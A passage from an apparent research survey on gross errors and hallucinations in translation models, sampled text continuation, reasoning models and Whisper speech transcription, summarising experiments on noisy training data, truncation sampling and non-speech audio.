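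They then put each of 30 common words at the start of each source sentence and checked whether the translation changed completely. At least one word had this effect on 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences, but on only 1 of 100 random ones. The counts were 42 and 2 with another measure of overlap, but 8 and 4 with exact matches.

The experiment is good evidence that memorized sentences are fragile, but weaker evidence that memorization makes them fragile. Many of the most memorized sentences were odd, like "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", and odd sentences might be fragile for other reasons. The experiment also used altered training sentences, while most users enter new ones.

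Larger models seem to withstand such changes well. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) altered English sentences in similar ways and gave them to M2M-100, a family of models that translates between 100 languages. None of the three M2M models hallucinated when translating into the five languages with the most training data. For languages with little data, the average hallucination rates were below 0.3%. The test used new sentences that the models had translated comparatively well before the change, so the models might still hallucinate when memorized examples are altered.

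### Mismatched training pairs

The second explanation is that the training data contain wrong translations. Developers collect much of their data from the web, using programs that can pair a sentence with text that doesn't translate it. Raunak and colleagues (2021) created four training sets by adding 21,000 mismatched pairs, in a different pattern each time, to the same 160,000 good pairs. They trained a model on each set and had each model translate the same 21 German sentences.

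| Mismatched pairs added | Outputs for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different target | 7 hallucinations, none oscillatory |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 16 oscillatory outputs |
| 21 sources, each with the same wrong target 1,000 times | The wrong targets, reproduced exactly |

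The patterns produced different errors. When many sources share a target, the model learns to produce that target for unrelated inputs, including sentences it has never seen. When one source has a thousand unrelated targets, the model can't predict any of them, and Raunak and colleagues (2021) suggest this makes its output unstable. In the last two patterns, the 21 test sentences were among the mismatched sources, so those models failed on sentences they had been trained to translate incorrectly.

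All five models got nearly the same average score on an ordinary test set, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the hallucinations. The effects were weaker in English-to-German translation, where the one-source, many-targets pattern made 48% of the outputs oscillatory instead of 76%. About 12% of the training pairs were deliberately wrong, so the experiment shows that noise can cause both kinds of hallucination, but not how many real hallucinations are due to noise.

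Some evidence from real systems also links these outputs to training data. The five hallucinations from Microsoft's system all came from sentence fragments ending in an abbreviation, such as "The Cougars are supposed to play No." The system turned each fragment into the headings for external links and references on German Wikipedia pages, which appear to come from its training data. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found offensive hallucinations that matched, word for word, supposed translations in the web data used to train the M2M models. In the 2022 annotation, however, only 4 of 44 distinct fully detached outputs were exact copies of training sentences. The others contained long stretches that were frequent in the training data.

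A filtering experiment gives more direct evidence. Raunak and colleagues (2022) trained one English-German model on all 48 million pairs in a public collection and another on the 37 million that passed standard checks of length and language. In a million translations, their detector found 37 hallucinations from the first model and none from the second. It found 8 from a third model, trained on data filtered with their own error detectors. The first model scored higher than the second on BLEU, a standard score based on word overlap, by 32.4 to 31.4.

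Filtering did not reduce the number of wrong physical units, with 141 errors before the standard filter and 151 after. It can remove bad examples without supplying good ones. When the researchers instead trained the model further on a mixture that included 20,000 artificial sentence pairs with correct units, the errors in 100,000 sentences fell from 19 to 2. Copying examples of rare units had a similar effect in the text normalization experiments.

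### Training on another model's output

Developers often train one translation model on another's translations. In knowledge distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's translations. In backtranslation, a model translates sentences from the target language into the source language to create extra training pairs. With either method, the model being trained could learn hallucinations from the other model's translations.

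Raunak and colleagues (2021) estimated the effect by automatically counting translations that looked unlike their source and either repeated a phrase or also appeared for other sources. The original 160,000 pairs contained 41 such translations. When a model trained without added noise translated the same sources, it produced 120. A model trained on many sources paired with shared wrong targets produced 688. When a model trained with that kind of noise backtranslated a million sentences, it produced 7,280.

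The smaller increase is hard to interpret, because models also give the same correct translation to sentences that differ slightly. In the 2022 annotation, a similar search for shared translations flagged 47 outputs, of which only 10 were hallucinations. The jump to 688 is harder to explain this way. But Raunak and colleagues (2021) didn't train new models on this data, so they didn't measure how many of the errors a student model would learn.

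Later results show that a student model can hallucinate less than its teacher. SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest M2M model, hallucinated much less in languages with little data, though Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found that it had copied some of its teacher's offensive outputs. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that students trained on several teacher translations of each sentence hallucinated less in most language pairs than students trained on one. The exception was English to Bambara, where the teacher was especially poor.

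### Cleaning the data for a restaurant-description generator

If noisy training data causes the errors, repairing it should remove them. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, tried this with small systems that turn a list of facts about a restaurant into a description. Crowd workers wrote the training descriptions, and up to 40% of these omitted or added facts. For example, one worker wrote that a coffee shop was in the city centre when the list gave its location as the riverside.

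They left the descriptions unchanged and used a script to correct each list of facts to match its description. In a manual check, the script had an error rate of about 4%. They then retrained the systems and counted all added, missing or wrong facts in the output as a share of all the facts in the input.

| System | Error rate with original data | Error rate with cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| TGen without reranking | 15.94% | 0.97% |
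| TGen with reranking | 4.27% | 0.12% |
| SC-LSTM | 31.51% | 29.37% |

In reranking, TGen produces several descriptions and a second network picks the one that seems to match the facts best. Cleaning the data helped more than reranking. It removed 94% of TGen's errors without reranking and 97% with it. On a harder test set with cleaned lists of facts, the best error rate with the standard reranker was 0.87%.

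But nearly all of these errors were omissions. With the original data and no reranking, TGen left out 15.77% of the facts and added only 0.06%. Cleaning the data reduced omissions to 0.56%, while additions rose slightly to 0.20%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that noisy data cause omissions, but it provides little evidence about invented content, which was rare from the start. SC-LSTM, a system with a different design, barely improved. Dušek and colleagues suspect that its design was poorly suited to this data set, in which case clean data alone would not fix it.

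### Getting it right on another try

A model can often translate a source sentence correctly even after getting it wrong, though bad training data may explain the wrong translation. Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) took 200 low-confidence translations and generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network. They used the version of COMET that needs no human translation to choose the best alternative. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by two thirds. They concluded that most hallucinations come from bad luck during generation. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to fix, which fits the idea that they stem more from the training data.

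Tang and colleagues got an even better result with ALMA-7B-R. They sampled 40 alternatives for each hallucinated translation and kept the one closest in meaning to the source, which raised 99.6% of the cases above their cutoff. The failures also depended on the language. Of the 2,178 sentences in one set that produced hallucinations in Chinese, only 7 also did so in German. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made hallucinations more likely in some languages but not in others.

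### Model size and data per language

Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) measured how the rate changes with a model's size and the amount of training data for a language. They tested translation between English and 32 other languages, in both directions, on about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences per direction. One detector looked for outputs that depended very little on the source, and another for repeated phrases. These are the average rates:

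| Model | Parameters | Languages with little data | Languages with a medium amount | Languages with plentiful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.034% | 0.000% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

The amount of training data affected the rate far more than model size did. Making the model 29 times larger reduced the average rate by only about a quarter for languages with little data, though by almost 90% for languages with a moderate amount. For languages with plentiful data, the three M2M models made about 5, 2 and 0 such errors in 20,000 translations. These counts are too small to measure the effect of size well, and by the 3/n rule the largest model's true rate could be as high as 0.015%.

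A few very bad cases raised the averages for languages with little data. The median rates for these languages were 2.9% for the smallest model, 1.4% for the medium one and 2.2% for the largest, so the largest model did worse than the medium one by this measure. Rates were also higher when translating out of English than into it, at 4.1% and 2.3% for the medium model.

SMaLL100 had the fewest parameters but by far the lowest hallucination rate for languages with little data. Its developers had trained it on equal amounts of text for each language pair. They had also made the part that writes the translation much smaller than the part that reads the source, which may make the model rely more on the source. Nobody has tested these two changes separately. Despite its low hallucination rate, SMaLL100 could still produce poor translations that stayed close to the source.

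More recent evidence on size is mixed. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) ran eight systems on 1,485 sentences in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, and used a detector to flag unsupported words in the English output. The small M2M model had 253 flagged translations and the medium one had 129. In NLLB, a newer family of translation models from Meta, the smaller model had 51 and the larger one had 70. But the detector also flagged 4.5% of correct human translations, which would be about 67 in a set of this size, so most of the flags for both NLLB models could be false alarms.

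### General language models as translators

Chatbots and other general language models fail somewhat differently. When Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT in March 2023 on the altered English sentences, its output was often in the wrong language or contained added text. In one case, the output was a statement that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. ChatGPT never got stuck repeating characters, as the older systems often did, and a second attempt usually fixed the problem.

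Some researchers have widened their definitions to include these failures. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts refusals and answers in the wrong language as hallucinations, and *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) distinguishes several ways language models add text. Rates from such studies cannot be compared with rates that cover only detached and oscillatory outputs.

Tang and colleagues used the same definition of hallucination for both kinds of system. The largest NLLB model they tested, with 3.3 billion parameters, had an average hallucination rate of 1.74%, nearly 14 times that of the language model ALMA-7B-R. Most of the gap came from Chinese, where NLLB produced 38,302 hallucinations. Across the other four languages, it produced three to four times as many as ALMA-7B-R. Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of ALMA-7B-R's hallucinations were still oscillatory, meaning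 they repeated words or phrases.

They then trained ALMA-7B-R to avoid its own mistakes. They had it translate millions more sentences, collected the hallucinations, and paired each bad translation $y_d$ with a better one $y_p$, chosen from the model's other attempts. In its basic form, the training minimises

$$-\log \pi(y_p\mid x)-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_p\mid x)}{\pi(y_d\mid x)}\right)$$

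where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a translation of the source $x$, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term makes the good translation more likely, and the second widens the gap between the good and the bad one. The average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%, with almost no loss of overall quality once they had mixed in more general training examples. In French, Italian and Spanish, which this training didn't cover, it fell from 0.27% to 0.03%.

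Both terms were necessary. The rate fell only to 0.078% with the first term alone, and it rose to 3.6% with the second alone because hallucinations in Russian increased from 186 to 83,836. The second term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a model can reduce it by making both translations less likely, which leaves more probability for other, possibly worse outputs.

The 96% reduction partly depends on how the researchers defined a hallucination, since the same scoring model selected the training examples and measured the result. At their loosest cutoff, the rate fell by 75%, from 1.07% to 0.27%. This is still a large improvement from a few thousand examples per language. ALMA-7B-R is a small model built on Llama 2, from 2023, so current frontier models may have lower rates even without such training.

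Languages with very little data remain difficult to translate. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models translating Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Hallucinations were widespread in both, and in many cases every translation in a set of medical conversations was unrelated to its source. Many of the invented sentences had religious themes, and some were racist or sexist or contained misinformation.

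## Continuing a text: what the training loss and random sampling let through

Readers can check a translation against its source, but the opening of a news story has many acceptable continuations. Gross errors in continuations are therefore passages that make no sense, contradict themselves or state something false. They occur partly because the training loss hardly changes when a model gives a small share of its probability to nonsense. When each word is then sampled at random, that small chance recurs at every word, and a large share of texts end up containing nonsense.

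### The cost of nonsense

The training loss is the average of $-\log P(x)$ over human-written texts $x$, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose someone alters a model so that a share $\varepsilon$ of all its probability goes to nonsense, and the probability of everything else shrinks in proportion. The probability of a real document falls from $P(x)$ to $(1-\varepsilon)P(x)$, so its loss rises by

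$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)P(x)\big]+\log P(x)=-\log(1-\varepsilon)\approx\varepsilon.$$

Giving 1% of the probability to nonsense therefore raises the loss by about 0.01 nats per document. If the document's total loss was 1,000 nats, that is an increase of one part in 100,000.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an extreme example of how a model can have a very good loss and still produce very bad samples. If a model produces pure noise 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an excellent model, its loss is at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, higher than the excellent model's. The paper is about image models, whose losses can differ by thousands of nats even on tiny pictures, so a difference of 4.61 nats is small.

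Giving too little probability to real text raises the loss far more than giving some to nonsense, because $-\log P(x)$ grows without limit as $P(x)$ approaches zero. If a model made one real document in 1,000 a million times less likely, its loss would rise by 13.8 nats on each of those documents, or 0.014 nats averaged over all documents. That is more than the increase from giving 1% of all probability to nonsense.

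The cheapest policy for a model that cannot tell exactly which words are impossible is to give every word a little probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{model}}=\lambda P_{\text{true}}+(1-\lambda)Q$$

Here $Q$ is nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary and $\lambda$ is close to 1. This is an idealization, and training still weakly favors removing the nonsense. The argument explains why a low loss doesn't rule out a tail, but it doesn't show how large a real model's tail is.

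### From words to texts

A model chooses one word at a time, so a small tail at each step adds up. If every choice has a 0.5% chance of being unreasonable, the chance of at least one unreasonable word in a 200-word text is

$$1-0.995^{200}\approx 63\%.$$

The chance that a 1,000-word text contains at least one unreasonable word is over 99%. The tail of unreasonable words adds only 0.005 nats per word to the loss, or about 1 nat over 200 words. In this simple model, where the chance of an unreasonable word is the same at every step, a text to which the tail adds $c$ nats of loss has probability $e^{-c}$ of containing no unreasonable words.

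One bad word can also spoil what follows, because the model is trained to predict the next word only on human text but in use has to continue its own output. Hewitt's group showed this with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four and mixes that prediction with a uniform distribution over all words. Its samples read normally until it drew a word from the uniform distribution. The model had never seen the resulting sequence, so from then on it could draw only from the uniform distribution, and the rest of the text was unrelated words. Neural networks handle unfamiliar contexts much better, so this is close to a worst case.

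### Cutting off the tail

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed the incoherence of sampled text on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but have too much probability in total. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens. In one sample about stranded whales, unrestricted sampling produced a "white-bat and umidauda migration" across Australia.

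Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. It sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a model has to continue "She poured the milk into the", and $p$ is 0.95:

| Next word | Model's probability | Probability after truncation |
|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| bowl | 0.25 | 0.260 |
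| jug | 0.15 | 0.156 |
| cup | 0.10 | 0.104 |
| pan | 0.06 | 0.063 |
| About 50,000 other tokens | 0.04 | 0 |

The probabilities of the first four words add up to only 0.90, so the rule keeps a fifth word. Without truncation, the model would pick one of the other tokens once in 25 draws, even though their average probability is below one in a million. Nucleus sampling removes the absurd tokens, but it also removes some that would be fine, like "blender".

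The older top-k rule always keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. With $k=40$, it would keep 35 doubtful words here, but it might remove good ones after "The", which thousands of words could follow. Another option is to lower the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 moves probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

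Holtzman and colleagues compared these rules by repetition and perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 12 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. An output counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
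| Likeliest token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, $k=40$ | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, $k=640$ | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, $p=0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Unrestricted sampling rarely produced repetition, but its text was much less predictable than human text. Always choosing the most likely token produced repetitive text that was too predictable. Nucleus sampling came closest to the perplexity of human text, though top-k sampling with 640 tokens was nearly as close. On a score that combined human ratings with a statistical test, nucleus sampling got 0.97, top-k with 640 tokens 0.94, and unrestricted sampling 0.67. Excluding the least likely tokens clearly helped, but the exact cutoff mattered less.

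Nucleus sampling can also exclude too many words. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so with $p=0.95$ no other word can follow. Hewitt and colleagues instead removed a word only if its probability was low both in absolute terms and relative to how widely the model spread probability over possible next words. Human raters found the resulting long documents more plausible. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, which means only that a person could have written the word there.

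### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, which makes it hard to check whether models really give too much probability to nonsense. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round this with an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the exact probability $p_L(x)$ of any string. They then trained new models on a million sampled sentences and measured each model's error on 500,000 others as

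$$\log p_M(x)-\log p_L(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the new model's probability. A negative value means the new model underestimates the string.

The new models consistently underestimated the probability of real sentences of the language, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. To find which strings received the missing probability, the researchers edited each test sentence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. As the edits accumulated, the models went from underestimating the probability of the resulting strings to overestimating it. They also overestimated the probability of most random strings.

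When the group trained models on more data, up to 30 million fresh sentences, the underestimation shrank at first and then levelled off. In a separate test with a fixed training set, a model learned the probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly after about five passes, but its errors on new sentences remained. A medium-sized GPT-2 did slightly better than a small one, but usually by less than the statistical uncertainty.

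This is direct evidence for the kind of mixture Hewitt's group described, but it doesn't give the total probability of ill-formed strings, so it doesn't show how often sampling would produce one. Thirty million sentences is also very little by current standards. LeBrun and colleagues warn that their artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one, although it should have been comparatively easy for models of the same design to learn.

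Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, looked for a similar problem in 19 much larger models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. These were mainly base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. For each model, they compared the loss on human text with the entropy, the average of $-\log P$ over tokens the model generates. The two would be equal in a perfect model. In these models, the entropy rose as the generated text got longer, a sign of accumulating errors.

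Larger models were not much better at continuing Wikipedia articles and stories. The gap between entropy and loss shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times larger would have a gap only about 20% smaller. For computer code the exponent was around −0.3, a reduction of about 75%. In the newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap on ordinary text shrank faster with size, with an exponent of about −0.13, or a reduction of 45%.

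Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the frequency of items falls with rank. In their simplified theory, a model goes off course when it generates something it saw only once in training. If the item of rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of this after $m$ training examples is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For ordinary text $\alpha$ is about 1, so the exponent is near zero and the chance barely falls with more data, because more data keeps bringing in new rare items. For code $\alpha$ is about 1.5, and the exponent is −1/3. Things seen only once also matter in the proofs that some factual errors must occur, which a later section covers. The match between theory and measurement rests on only three data sets, and the entropy gap they measured does not give the number of gross errors.

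### Errors in generated news

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, counted errors using a method called Scarecrow, in which ten trained crowd workers read each paragraph, mark every faulty passage and label it with one of ten types. They collected nearly 42,000 marked passages in 1,308 paragraphs, each continuing the first sentence of a news article. The paragraphs came from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Grover (1.5 billion, trained on news), GPT-3 (175 billion) and human journalists. To compare models, they used nucleus sampling with $p=0.96$ for every model and measured the share of the text that each type of error covered.

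Larger models made fewer factual errors that a reader would recognize, such as "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau". They also violated common sense less often and wrote fewer incoherent passages. Departures from the prompt, faulty grammar and faulty arithmetic stopped declining between the mid-sized models and GPT-3. One text converted £1,000 to $18,868. Grammar did improve with size when measured by the number of errors instead of the amount of text they covered.

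Self-contradiction and redundancy were more common in some larger models than in GPT-2 Small. The small model's text was so often incoherent or off the subject that it rarely made a clear point it could later contradict, so its lower rates don't mean it reasoned better. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the smaller models, but in longer passages that kept rephrasing one idea.

The decoding rule made as much difference as the model, so a comparison of two models can largely reflect their decoding settings. When GPT-3 always output the most likely token, its text had more errors than text from GPT-2 XL, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. Adding a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time it appears, reduced GPT-3's errors to about the human level. The penalty reduced errors at every temperature and value of $p$ tested. Without it, more random sampling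 made the text stray from the prompt more and repeat itself less.

The human-level result is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from only 51 GPT-3 paragraphs and some of the errors marked in the human text were stray links and advertisements left in by web scraping. Individual workers also missed most errors. One worker typically marked only 14% of the faulty arithmetic and 31% of the off-prompt text that the other nine had marked between them. Claims that a reader would have to look up were marked "needs Google", which the group did not count as an error, so a fluent paragraph about an event that never happened could have a perfect score.

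### Wrong continuations with a high probability

Truncation can't remove an error to which the model assigns a high probability. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.40, nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ keeps both, and rescaling raises the probability of the wrong answer to 0.58. Always taking the most likely token would give the wrong answer every time. Holtzman's group saw a milder case in their own nucleus sample about the stranded whales, where the text began to describe the whales as if they were birds.

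Training data can lead a model to assign high probabilities to wrong answers, as it did for the translation models that reproduced mismatched targets exactly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined which kinds of false data have this effect. He trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data and followed a consistent false rule in the other.

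He measured the outcome in two ways. Pair accuracy is the share of problems for which the model scores the correct solution higher than the wrong one in the data. The summed share is the correct solution's probability divided by the total probability of the correct solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: summed share | False rule: summed share |
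|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The measures disagree because random errors can take many forms, on average 12 per problem. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong would give 50% probability to the correct solution and split the other 50% among 12 wrong ones, about 4% each. The correct solution is more probable than any single wrong one, so pair accuracy is 100%, yet a solution sampled from the model is wrong half the time. The summed share is 50%, which correctly indicates no preference. The summed share is therefore the relevant measure for the rate of wrong outputs under random sampling.

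By that measure, the largest model had a modest preference for correct solutions over those with random errors, but no preference for correct solutions over those that followed the false rule. The figures for the false rule are slightly below 50% mainly because the solutions that followed it were shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. In a second set of problems, the preference for correct solutions over those with random errors appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters.

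The very low shares of the smallest models don't mean that they favored falsehoods. When Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions alone, the smallest still gave 36% of the probability he measured to wrong solutions that never appeared in its data. That figure fell to 7%, 3% and 0.3% in successively larger models. Here the tail did shrink quickly with model size, perhaps because simple mathematics is far narrower than general text.

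Further experiments on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with shares of 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a false rule. When a single digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the data contained, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. A model can learn errors that follow a pattern much as it learns correct answers. Krestnikov had argued that models reject more complicated false rules more strongly, but withdrew this claim after the summed share did not rise with complexity. Correct solutions also prevailed over one simple false rule for reasons he could not explain, so consistency alone doesn't determine the outcome.

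### Decoding in current models

Most people use post-trained models, whose next-token distributions have much less of a tail to cut off. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated that post-training reduced the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama models two- to fivefold. At the start of an answer, post-training could reduce it from 12 to 1.2. The number usually fell further as the text went on, whereas Cao's group found rising entropy in base models. The difference may come from the sampling, since Yang's group used nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ and Cao's group used the full distribution.

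This helps to explain why chatbots can write long, coherent answers although their base models accumulate errors. However, in the tests by Cao and colleagues, both post-training and a lower temperature reduced entropy but increased the loss on human text, which means the models covered less of what people write. The largest post-trained models had too little entropy.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, can get stuck repeating themselves when sampling is not random enough. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted an output as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its outputs and one with 32 billion in 37%.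 Another small model looped in 30% of its outputs, while the larger model whose outputs it had learned from looped in 4%. That small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

They suggest that a model can choose an easy repetition over a correct step that is hard to learn. Suppose the training data takes the correct next step 70% of the time and repeats an earlier remark 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the correct step from four others spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Repetition, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so a model that always takes the most likely choice will keep repeating itself. The same splitting inflated the pair accuracy of Krestnikov's correct solutions, but here it makes the correct step less likely than the repetition.

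Raising the temperature mostly stopped the loops, but the small models' outputs were still longer than their teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap that leaves the learning errors in place. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advises keeping the temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics.

Some gross errors in commercial models come from the software that runs them, not from training. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a change meant to speed up the software had occasionally given a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Truncation doesn't prevent this, because it keeps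 high-probability tokens. The company reversed the change and added tests for unexpected characters. InfoQ (2025) reports that a separate compiler bug, in the code for top-k selection, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

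## Speech transcription: sentences nobody said

A transcription model also writes text one token at a time, but every word should match something said in the recording. When the recording contains a long pause or only background noise, the model may write a fluent sentence anyway. The best-studied example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. Its encoder converts sound into vectors in 30-second windows, and its decoder predicts each token of the transcript from those vectors and the tokens it has already written.

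Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. Nobody guaranteed the transcripts' accuracy, as *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) notes. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers said Whisper had made up passages and whole sentences, though OpenAI promoted it as approaching "human level robustness and accuracy". Users still download one version, large-v3, about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026).

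### Invented sentences in recorded speech

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when someone is speaking. They used interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and ran every clip through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, while correctly transcribed words did not, so they used a program to find clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. They then checked these clips by hand.

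They confirmed invented text in 187 clips (1.4%). Across both runs, 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate. After one speaker's remark about a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a garbled passage that mentioned a "terror knife" and someone killing "a number of people". After another speaker mentioned Cinderella dancing with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The group judged that 38% of the 312 transcripts contained potentially harmful inventions. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, invented names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and text such as a YouTuber's sign-off or a made-up web address in 8%. The group judged only the text and did not study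 what happened to anyone who relied on it.

Clips from speakers with aphasia contained inventions more often than clips from the other speakers (1.7% compared with 1.2%) and had far more time without speech (41% of the recording compared with 15%). But pauses explain only part of the problem. Within each group, clips with inventions had only slightly longer pauses than the rest. In a statistical model that also included age, education and other characteristics, increasing the share of time without speech from 15% to 41% raised the odds of an invention by about 28%, while ten extra spoken words raised them by about 75%.

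When the group reran the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Whisper still invented text in only 12. Chance can't explain this drop, because about 80% of the clips that failed in one of the first two runs had also failed in the other. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced nothing comparable on the same clips. But the researchers had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the result doesn't measure the other services' error rates.

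### Why word error rate misses them

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of words the system got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number actually spoken. A rare invention hardly affects this average. The clips in the aphasia study contained about 14 spoken words each, so adding ten invented words to 1.2% of the transcripts would raise the word error rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Mishearing one word in 120 would have the same effect. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can easily recognize "orchestra violence" as "orchestra violins", but an invented quotation can permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker.

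The word error rate of a single clip also doesn't reliably indicate whether its transcript contains invented words. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had annotators listen to 3,611 difficult clips from companies' earnings calls and mark any words in seven models' transcripts that matched no sound in the recording. Transcripts with and without invented words had widely overlapping word error rates, and some with invented words had rates as low as 6.25%. Word error rate can also exaggerate a rare failure. On a set of Malaysian recordings, Zolkepli found that runaway repetitions in about 1% of clips raised one model's word error rate from 34% to 61%.

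### Audio without speech

If nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty and any text is an error, but the word error rate is undefined because $N$ is zero. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, silence and other sounds, after removing anything labelled as speech, singing or music. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching".

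Zolkepli tested three versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. These are the shares for which each version produced words:

| Type of clip | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room noise | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

Counting outputs that contained only a punctuation mark, all three versions failed on every clip.

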